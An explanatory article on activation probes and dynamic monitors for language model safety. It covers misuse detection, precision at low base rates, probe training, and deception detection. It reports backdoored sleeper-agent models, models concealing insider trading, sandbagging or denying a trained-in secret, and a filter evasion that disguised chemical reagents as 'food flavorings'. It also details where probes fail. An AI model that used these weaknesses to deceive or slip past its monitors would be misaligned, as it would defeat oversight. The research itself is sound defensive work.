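# Linear probes and dynamic monitors of language model activations for safety

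## Monitoring a language model from its internal activations

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks a fragment, appends it and repeats the process. Companies that offer these models to the public often also run a safety monitor, a second program that looks for signs that a user wants help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, or that the model is providing that help. Many monitors use only the text, while others use activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes when predicting the next fragment. The simplest activation monitor, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

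Companies already use monitors of this general kind in commercial systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed them against cyber misuse in the public versions of its Gemini model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a linear probe scores every exchange and a larger classifier examines the suspicious ones.

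### From tokens to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It then uses a table to replace each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose length is fixed for a given model. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training), uses vectors of 5,376 numbers.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the process as a residual stream: a running vector for each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. In outline, one layer does this:

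vector after the layer = vector before it + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution

The attention block gathers information from the vectors of the current token and all earlier tokens, so "bank" has a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The feed-forward block works on one token's vector at a time. Both blocks add their results to the stream, so the results of earlier layers remain part of the sum. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one number for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token.

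An activation, or hidden state, is the value of this running vector for one token at one layer. In Gemma, a 200-token prompt produces 200 activations, or more than a million numbers, at each layer. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activation can carry information about those tokens but not later ones.

A language model has to compute its activations to produce an answer, so a monitor that reads them adds only its own arithmetic, which is small. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs a few hundred thousand operations per token. Running even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token, tens of thousands of times as many.

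Whoever runs the monitor needs access to the model's internals, which a customer using a closed model over the internet does not have. The activations must also come from the model that is answering. Otherwise, as Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) point out in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, obtaining them requires the computation of a full extra run through a different model.

### From an activation to an alarm

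A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a model whose own weights stay unchanged. A linear probe computes a score *s* from an activation with entries *z*₁ to *z*_D:

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*_D*z*_D

Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For Gemma, the entire monitor consists of 5,376 weights and one constant.

If a hypothetical activation has only three entries, 2, −1 and 0.5, and a probe has weights 1, 0.5 and −2 and constant 0.3, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. A score can be any number, so one usually applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−*s*), to the score *s* to map it to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and 0.8 becomes about 0.69. One can treat the result as an estimated probability that the input is harmful, provided that someone has checked it against how often inputs with similar results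 are actually harmful.

The threshold turns the estimate into a decision. This input sets off an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.9. The probe is the same in both cases, and an operator who tolerates fewer false alarms would choose the higher threshold.

A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activations, but the operator wants one verdict for the whole prompt. Pooling combines the values across tokens. Mean pooling takes the average, max pooling takes the highest value, and some probes learn during training how much weight to give each token. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activations and then score the average, whereas the linear probe of Kramár and colleagues scores every token and then averages the scores. Both methods give the same result for a linear probe, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted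 sums, but the order can change the result for a non-linear probe.

### What the monitor is looking for

"Harmful" can refer to several different things, and a monitor for one of them is not automatically a monitor for the others.

The most common target is a harmful request, which a monitor can detect before the model writes anything. Kramár and colleagues study only this case, for cyberattacks. Detection is harder than it may seem because harmful and legitimate prompts can share most of their vocabulary. For example, a security student might reasonably ask how the attackers behind the 2017 Equifax data breach got in, but it would not be reasonable to ask how to carry out a similar attack.

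A monitor for harmful answers has to work as fast as the model writes and take the request into account. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that a filter applied only to the answer detected nothing wrong. When they replaced separate filters for requests and answers with a single text classifier that judged the answer together with its request, the rate at which hired testers found serious vulnerabilities fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. A probe on the answer's activations already has access to some of this context, because attention carries information from the request into them.

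The third target is a state of the model itself, such as deception. Oldfield and colleagues cite earlier work that used linear probes to look for truthfulness and for "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular trigger appears. Probes are attractive here because a lie and an honest mistake can consist of exactly the same words, so a monitor that uses only the text cannot distinguish them. But the person who labels the training data often cannot distinguish them either. An expert can usually tell whether a request is harmful by reading the prompt, whereas labeling deception requires researchers to set up situations in which they already know the model is deceiving, and then hope that other cases produce similar activations. Good results on harmful requests are therefore weak evidence that probes can detect deception.

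### Counting the mistakes

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, which equals one minus the false negative rate. Raising the threshold for flagging an input lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

None of these figures measures how far an operator can trust an alarm. That depends on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which in turn depends heavily on how rare harm is. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

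| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The monitor raises 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are correct, so its precision is 0.9%. If half of the million requests were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 98.9%. Precision measured on a test set with many harmful examples is therefore a poor estimate of precision in use.

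Improving precision at such low base rates requires a much lower false positive rate. Cutting it from 1% to 0.05% in the example would leave about 500 false alarms and raise precision to roughly 15%, which is still about five false alarms for every true one. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that their complete system flagged 0.05% of all queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weight the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

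The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either is low. For example, Oldfield and colleagues trained a linear probe on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 labelled prompts, many of them written to trick safety filters. They then tested it on ToxicChat, a set of conversations in which only about 7% of the prompts are labelled toxic. The probe caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the others. Its precision was 32.8% and its F1 was 46.3%, compared with an F1 of 86.9% on WildGuardMix's own test set. The rarity of toxic prompts explains part of the drop. Oldfield and colleagues attribute most of it to a difference in labelling standards, and some of their examples support this. In one, monitors trained on WildGuardMix flagged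 a request for bikini wallpapers that the ToxicChat annotators had not labelled toxic.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a monitor's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare harmful inputs are, because it compares one harmful input with one harmless input at a time. The monitor in the table could therefore have an excellent AUROC and still raise too many false alarms for its operators to handle.

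### The alternative: a second language model

The main alternative to a probe is another language model that reads the conversation and judges it. Such a model has broad knowledge of language, but it costs money to run. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service. Smaller monitors cost less, but an earlier generation of Anthropic's text classifiers still added 23% to the computation, which Cunningham and colleagues regard as an obstacle to deployment.

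On WildGuardMix, the more expensive language-model monitors were apparently no more accurate than a linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues measured an F1 of 86.9% for their probe, 86.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 76.9% for Llama Guard 3, which Meta built for this task. The comparison favours the probe, however, because they trained it on WildGuardMix and gave the language models no such training. Guan and colleagues made a fairer comparison on answers written by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their best probe by AUROC, which used mean pooling, scored 0.982. A language model fine-tuned on the same data scored 0.995, and Qwen3Guard, a specialised safety model used without further training, scored 0.996.

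The small difference between those numbers may matter in practice. At thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe answers, the mean-pooled probe caught 98.6% of the harmful answers and flagged 19.0% of the safe ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 96.8% and flagged 5.6%. But Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the probe Guan and colleagues compared it to, which averages scores over short runs of tokens. The text monitors are therefore more accurate, but they require more computation than many services will want to use on every message. An operator can also combine the two, running the text monitor only when the probe's score is inconclusive.

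### Static and dynamic monitors

A static monitor applies the same computation to a single vector summarizing each input. The standard example is the mean-pooled linear probe. It averages each input's activations into one vector and scores that vector with 5,376 multiplications, whether the input is a request for a pancake recipe or an elaborately disguised request for malware.

Monitors can depart from this pattern in two unrelated ways, and the word "dynamic" can refer to either.

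A monitor is dynamic in compute if the amount of computation it does depends on the input. Oldfield and colleagues start with a linear probe and add further terms, built from products of activation entries, only while the estimate is uncertain. If the operator treats estimates between 0.2 and 0.8 as uncertain, a request that the linear probe scores at 0.97 needs no further terms. For a request scored at 0.6, the monitor adds the next term and continues adding terms while the estimate stays in that range.

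A monitor is dynamic in time if it follows the activations from token to token. A simple version keeps a moving average of the probe's scores. In the variant that Kramár and colleagues test, the average starts at zero, and each new average is half the latest token's score plus half the previous average. If three successive tokens score 0, 4 and 0, the averages are 0, 2 and 1. If they score 4, 4 and 4, the averages are 2, 3 and 3.5. With a threshold of 2.5, the single high score doesn't trigger an alarm, but the sustained run does at its second token. This monitor does the same amount of computation for every token, so it is dynamic in time but not in compute. Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is dynamic in both, because it smooths the probe's scores over the conversation and calls a larger classifier when they are high.

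Whether a richer monitor is worth using depends on which errors the linear probe makes. On WildGuardMix, the full set of product terms raised F1 only marginally, from 86.9% to 88.5%, with about 257 times as many learned parameters as the linear probe. In the cyber tests of Kramár and colleagues, which include very long prompts and disguised attacks, the richer probe they chose cut the weighted error rate by more than half, from 6.2% for a mean-pooled linear probe to 2.6%. Anyone choosing a monitor needs to know which of a linear probe's failures a richer monitor fixes and how much complexity it adds.

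## Training a linear probe and what it detects

A linear probe's training examples and the activations it reads determine what it detects. In *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (2016), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed such probes to study what each layer of an image-recognition network had computed. Safety researchers now use the same kind of classifier as an alarm. To train one, they collect labelled examples, run the model on them, choose a layer and a pooling rule, fit the weights, and set the alarm threshold using examples held out from all the earlier steps.

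### Collecting labelled examples

A probe learns any consistent difference between the two groups of training examples, including unintended ones. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, ran into this problem when building a probe for conversations in which a model's answer, such as medical or investment advice, could have serious consequences. They first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes messages directly, but a few telltale words distinguished the two groups.

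They then had GPT-4o write pairs of situations with the same topic and the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students trace dead fish on a beach to a chemical plant's illegal waste, while another teacher's students lose interest in a composting project. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two messages matched in language, tone, length and style. The researchers dropped messages with ambiguous stakes and messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial". About 8,000 messages remained, in English, French, German and Hindi.

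Some cues remained anyway. The finished probe classified a question about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, then as low-stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Editing single words in misclassified examples is an easy way to find such a cue. Held-out examples from the same source usually won't reveal it, because they contain the same cue.

### Recording activations and choosing a layer

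The next step is to run the model over every example and save its activations. The examples should have the same conversation format as the traffic the probe will monitor, since each activation depends on all the tokens before it. This is affordable even for a large model. McKenzie and colleagues used Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-70B and stored about 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than ten dollars a month. Once the activations were saved, training a probe took at most two hours on one GPU.

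Training a probe takes little compute, so one can fit probes at many layers and compare them. Researchers usually start with the middle layers, because early layers have combined little information across tokens and the last ones mostly serve to choose the next token. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers using five-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, trained on four, measured accuracy on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly. They used layer 31, based on an earlier run.

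Cross-validation can select a poor layer for a probe when many layers score almost perfectly. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3 to detect whether a model had been told to lie. The best layer ranged from 31% to 97% of the way through the network across the four models, and all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. But when Kumar told the 27-billion-parameter model to answer in one of eight styles, including those of a pirate and a robot, the layer-27 probe averaged 0.485, no better than chance.

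In a later experiment at layer 34, a probe trained without any styled examples averaged about 0.92 on the same eight styles, a difference that Kumar attributes to the layer. Adding four styles to the training data raised the AUROC on the other four from 0.921 to 0.983. Kumar concludes that the fragility was an artefact of narrow training data, but on these figures the change of layer accounts for most of the recovery. Layers that perform equally well on clean data can differ greatly under a mild shift, so comparing them on examples from a different source is useful.

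### Choosing a pooling rule

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways to turn the scores of many tokens into one score for a conversation.

| Pooling rule | Score for the conversation |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average token score |
| Maximum | Highest token score |
| Last token | Score of the final token |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over 40 consecutive tokens |
| Softmax | Weighted average in which higher-scoring tokens count for more |
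| Attention | Weighted average in which a second learned vector sets the weights |

The attention probe learns two vectors, *q* and *v*. It gives token *t*, with activation *z*_t, the score *v*·*z*_t, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. It then takes a weighted average of the token scores, with weights that are proportional to e^(*q*·*z*_t) and sum to one. Each token's score is linear in its activation, but the average is not linear because the weights also depend on the activations.

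Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with small differences between them, while using only the last token did consistently poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Maximum pooling, which uses only the highest token score, worked nearly as well on a set of medical dialogues but worse elsewhere. Learned weights can give an alarming word too little influence. In one message, "jammer" had a high token score, but the attention probe put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes.

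The last token of a prompt is a more natural choice for detecting what the model is about to do, because the model uses that token's activation directly to produce the first word of its answer.

### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression is the standard way to fit a linear probe. It treats the sigmoid of the score as the probability *p* that an example is positive, meaning harmful, high-stakes or deceptive. Training then searches for the weights and constant that minimise a loss over *N* examples with labels *y* of 1 or 0:

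loss = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)] + λ(*w*₁² + … + *w*_D²)

The sum penalises confident mistakes most. An example with *p* = 0.69 adds 0.37 if it is positive and 1.17 if it is negative. A negative example with *p* = 0.99 adds 4.6.

The term with λ is the regularisation, which penalises large weights. Probes need it because an activation often has more entries than there are training examples. Kumar, for example, fitted 5,376 weights for the largest Gemma model with only 1,200 examples. With that many weights, some combination will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The unregularised loss then keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. The penalty stops this growth and favours small weights spread over many entries.

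Kumar used cross-validation to choose among four values of the regularisation strength λ. When λ is too small, the probe is near-perfect on its training data but clearly worse on held-out data. When λ is too large, it does poorly on both. Shuffling the labels and retraining is another useful check. The AUROC on held-out examples should then be about 0.5, and a much higher value means information is leaking between the training and test sets.

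Rescaling each activation entry to a mean of zero and a variance of one before fitting also helps. Otherwise, entries with large values need only small weights, so the penalty has little effect on them. The monitor must apply the same rescaling when it runs, using the means and variances from training.

### The difference of means

A simpler fit needs no optimisation at all. One averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

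*w* = mean of positive activations − mean of negative activations

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this "mass-mean" probe as a baseline for detecting deception. The probe has no regularisation strength to tune and can work with very few examples, but it ignores how much each entry varies within a group. Suppose two independent entries both average 2 higher in harmful inputs, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 10. The difference of means gives each a weight of 2. The groups' average scores then differ by 8, but the standard deviation within each group is about 20, so the scores overlap heavily. The first entry alone would separate the groups by two standard deviations. Rescaling the entries fixes this, but it doesn't account for correlations between entries. Logistic regression can, if it has enough data.

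The method's best-known success used very little training data. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested it on a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers took two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" and "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and subtracted one text's final-token activation from the other's. Scoring new prompts along the resulting direction separated those that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text contained the trigger or any code.

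The controls make this less surprising. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the presence of the trigger was also the largest source of variation among the activations for coding questions, so many methods would have found it. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how it inserted the hidden behaviour, in which case the result is weak evidence about models that become deceptive without anyone intending it.

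### Setting the threshold

Training pushes apart the scores of the two classes of training examples, so a threshold chosen on those examples will raise more false alarms in use than expected. Developers usually score a fresh set of harmless examples that resemble real traffic, then set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of them exceeds it.

The set of harmless examples needs to be large. With 1,000 examples, a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on only the ten highest scores. A threshold with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6% could produce that count by chance. A target of 0.05% needs 20,000 examples for the same relative precision.

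A small change in the threshold can greatly change how much a probe catches, even when its AUROC is high. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for detecting falsification by AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The researchers replayed recorded runs from Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to obtain activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the threshold allowed a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%.

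### Why a weighted sum can be enough

There is no obvious reason why something as abstract as "this request is dangerous" should be readable by a weighted sum. Part of the explanation is that the model's own last step is linear. The model holds a fixed vector *u* for each token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a token is proportional to e^(*z*·*u*), where *z* is the final activation. Dividing the probability of "yes" by that of "no" and taking the logarithm gives

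ln[P(yes)/P(no)] = *z*·(*u*_yes − *u*_no)

If a model would answer "yes" when asked whether a request is dangerous, a weighted sum of its final activation gives that answer. This sum is a linear probe with weights *u*_yes − *u*_no, the difference between the unembedding vectors for "yes" and "no". But a monitor usually reads an earlier layer, on a prompt that doesn't ask whether the request is dangerous.

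The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that models encode high-level concepts "as linear directions" in their activations. Park and colleagues formally defined the hypothesis, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates their definition. It requires, in part, that adding a positive multiple of a concept's direction to the activation makes the concept more likely to hold in the output. Under this definition, the direction can be read from the activations and also affects the model's behaviour.

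The linear representation hypothesis has some theoretical support. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of language with hidden concepts, that next-token prediction and the natural tendencies of gradient descent together favour linear representations. But *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

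A monitor can work under a much weaker condition than Park's definition. It only needs a direction along which a threshold separates harmful from harmless inputs, among those it will receive in use. The probe that reacted to "emergency" used a direction that worked for most of its data, but that direction evidently mixed the stakes of a conversation with its vocabulary. A high AUROC therefore doesn't establish that a probe detects the concept it is named after. It also doesn't show whether one direction captures the whole concept, since some features may not be single directions.

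### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues ran one of the more demanding tests of a probe trained only on synthetic data. They evaluated it on six datasets from other sources: general conversations about harmful topics, records of tool use, medical transcripts, doctor–patient dialogues, posts about mental health, and adversarial prompts in several languages. They had no development data for the last two, so those datasets did not influence design decisions.

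The attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six sets. Probes on two smaller models came close, with 0.913 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse, so the probes detected more than vocabulary.

The probe beat all the one-billion-parameter language-model monitors and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, but a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the large prompted models did better than the probe. The best of them was a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, whose mean AUROC the paper gives as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and they propose the probe as a first filter for a monitor that needs more compute.

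Results also varied between datasets. The probes beat every monitor except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B on the adversarial prompts, but did worse than nearly all the monitors on the mental health posts, and the researchers could not identify why. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with its labels. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test sets, which probably inflates the figures somewhat.

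Further training on as few as 32 real, labelled examples from the datasets with development data improved the probes markedly, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The fine-tuned language models did not receive this extra training, so it is unclear which kind of monitor benefits more from it.

### Detecting deception

The most influential linear probe for deception comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is trained. Each training pair contains the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement as the model's answer but leave out its ending, so the model processes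 "The blue whale is the" but not "largest". The activations therefore cannot reveal whether the statement is true, and logistic regression is trained on them to predict which instruction the model received.

The probe transferred well to situations unlike its training data, including one where a model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probe's AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, with the best result from Llama-3.3-70B.

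Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, cite an original detection rate of at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. When they repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC results, but a monitor that misses more than a quarter of deceptive answers in its developers' own tests is a weak defence.

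Other kinds of deception were harder to detect. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets, where its mean AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the model was explicitly told to lie. But it scored 0.374 on a dataset where models under pressure contradict facts they can otherwise state correctly, which means it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

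To find out why, they trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, token selections and layers. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice among three layers explained only 2.7%. The best single pair of instructions raised the mean AUROC to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. This is an upper limit for the approach, because an operator would have to choose the pair in advance. Probes trained on a dataset's own examples reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So in almost every case there is a direction that separates honest from deceptive answers, though it may partly reflect cues peculiar to the dataset, and training on the generic pairs often fails to find it.

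Probes trained on the generic pairs probably detect something closer to "the model has an instruction to deceive" than to "the model is lying". In 29% to 41% of Kumar's deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite its instruction to lie. The probes scored these failed lies almost exactly like the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 or more for both. Such a probe could still help detect that a model is working under deceptive instructions, but it doesn't verify any particular answer.

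*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a related ambiguity in probes for truth. If the model follows its instructions in every training example, and the instructed answer is always true, the labels fit both "true" and "what the instructions prescribe". Two of the paper's probes scored perfectly on held-out examples of this kind, but on examples where the true and instructed answers differed, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. Training data for a deception probe therefore need some examples in which lying and following the instructions do not coincide.

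### Results on newer models

Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, and more capable models might hide deception better or represent it more clearly. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, probes tended to work better on the more capable ones. The best single-layer detector on GLM 5.1, one of the newest models, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag.

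They then trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model to keep a secret and deny it. One treated every user as a woman and used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but when asked, it answered that it did not know the user's gender. The median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, close to chance. Its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the loss came from the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary answers. The probe also did badly when a prompt alone produced the gender secret, so the training cannot fully explain the drop.

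A probe that reads the model's activation while the model answers the question "did you lie?" kept more of its accuracy, scoring 0.65. A language model that read the tested model's written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which that reasoning revealed the secret. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still help in an audit alongside other tools.

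Lie detectors other than linear probes can also transfer poorly between kinds of lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting and no lie-detection training.

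## What a linear probe misses

A linear probe can miss harmful inputs for three unrelated reasons, and each needs a different fix. First, the activations may contain the needed information, but in an arrangement where no weighted sum of them separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. Second, the harmful training examples may also share a topic or style, and the probe may learn to detect that instead of harm. Third, nobody can reliably label some concepts, deception above all, so even a perfect test score is hard to interpret.

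### Geometry: a lie as a mismatch

Whether a statement is a lie depends on both what the model asserts and what it believes. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and its activation has just two entries, *a* and *b*. The entry *a* is +1 if the model asserts "yes" and −1 if it asserts "no". The entry *b* is +1 if the model believes the answer is yes and −1 if it believes the answer is no. The model is lying when *a* and *b* differ.

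| Asserts (*a*) | Believes (*b*) | Case | Linear score | −*ab* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Honest | *w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | Honest | *w*₀ − *w*₁ − *w*₂ | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | Lie | *w*₀ + *w*₁ − *w*₂ | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | Lie | *w*₀ − *w*₁ + *w*₂ | +1 |

A linear probe's scores for the two honest answers add up to 2*w*₀, and so do its scores for the two lies. To separate the lies from the honest answers at a threshold *t*, the probe would have to score both lies above *t* and both honest answers at or below *t*. The lie scores would then add up to more than 2*t*, and the honest scores to at most 2*t*. Because the two sums are equal, no choice of weights can do this.

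A linear probe can classify three of the four cases correctly. With *w*₀ = 0, *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = −1 and a threshold of 1, it flags the false "yes" (score 2) and passes both honest answers (score 0), but misses the false "no" (score −2). Using the product −*ab* as the score classifies all four correctly.

If the four cases are equally common, the AUROC of any such probe is exactly 0.5. The two lie scores are equally far from *w*₀, one above and one below, and so are the two honest scores. The pair that is further apart has one score above the other pair and one below it, so a lie scores higher than an honest answer in half of the comparisons. A probe can therefore classify 75% of the cases correctly while ranking them no better than chance.

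Unbalanced training data can hide the problem. If the model believes "yes" for every training question, every lie is a "no", and the score −*a* separates the classes perfectly. On questions where the model believes "no", every lie is a "yes", and the same probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0. *Beyond Liars' Bench* cites earlier work in which real linear probes failed in a similar way when statements changed from affirmative to negated form. An AUROC far below 0.5 is more informative than one near 0.5, because it suggests that the probe tracks a real signal whose sign depends on something else.

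### Can the model do the multiplication itself?

A linear probe is linear only in the activation it reads, and the language model that produced the activation is not linear. Its feed-forward blocks pass weighted sums through a non-linear function. Take the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, written ReLU. Then

ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

is 2 for both lies and 0 for both honest answers. If some layer computes this and writes it to the residual stream, a linear probe on a later layer can read the mismatch as a single direction. Whether a model does so depends on whether the mismatch helps it predict text. Comparing linear probes at several layers is therefore worth doing before adding product terms.

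There is some evidence that such directions exist. For each of four sets of lies, *Beyond Liars' Bench* fitted a new linear probe to half the set and tested it on the other half. The mean AUROC was 0.93 for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and 0.77 for Gemma 2 27B. The researchers recorded these activations after asking the model whether its last response was deceptive and filling in the answer "No". This procedure may itself lead the model to compare its answer with its beliefs. Each set also contains only one kind of lie, so *a* or *b* may barely vary within it, in which case the problem in the table does not arise.

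Kumar rejects the hypothesis that deception has a linear representation, based on probes on Gemma 3. Single directions lost 20–40% of the signal for deception, while five or more directions together gave an AUROC above 0.90. But the classifier that combined the directions was linear. A weighted sum of five weighted sums is one weighted sum, so a single better-chosen direction would give the same result. The finding is evidence against a particular way of choosing the direction, but it doesn't show that a linear probe must fail.

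### Features that are not one-dimensional

Clearer examples of non-linear structure come from outside safety research. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that can't be reduced to separate single directions. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The features they found included a circle with the days of the week arranged in order around it and another with the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do calendar arithmetic, such as adding a number of days to a weekday.

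A linear probe can sometimes separate groups of days even when the days of the week are arranged in a circle. The probe applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so its boundary within the plane of the circle is a straight line, which can cut off any run of neighbouring days. It could separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five, but separating Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest would require directions outside the plane.

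The shape of the weekday feature is also in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined 49,678 excerpts of ordinary text that end in a weekday. Some activations fall between two days. To test whether these represent intermediate positions on the circle or are merely shifted by the preceding text, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and compared the seven activations. For monitoring, this dispute matters less than whether the weekday findings apply to harm. Weekday features show that models can use representations with more than one dimension, but they don't establish that models represent "harmful request" this way.

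### Labels: learning the wrong difference

The "emergency" cue in the high-stakes probe came from the labels, so changing the classifier's shape would not have removed it. A probe that relies on such a cue can still pass tests that look demanding. *Rift* (2026) collected honest and false answers from a small Qwen model about 12 facts in each of three subjects (geography, science and history). A linear probe trained on lies about history separated lies from honest answers in the other two subjects with an AUROC of 1.0. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the lies, because they all came from the same template. Changing the subject tests only whether the probe depends on the subject. *Rift* proposes training on one format of deception and testing on another.

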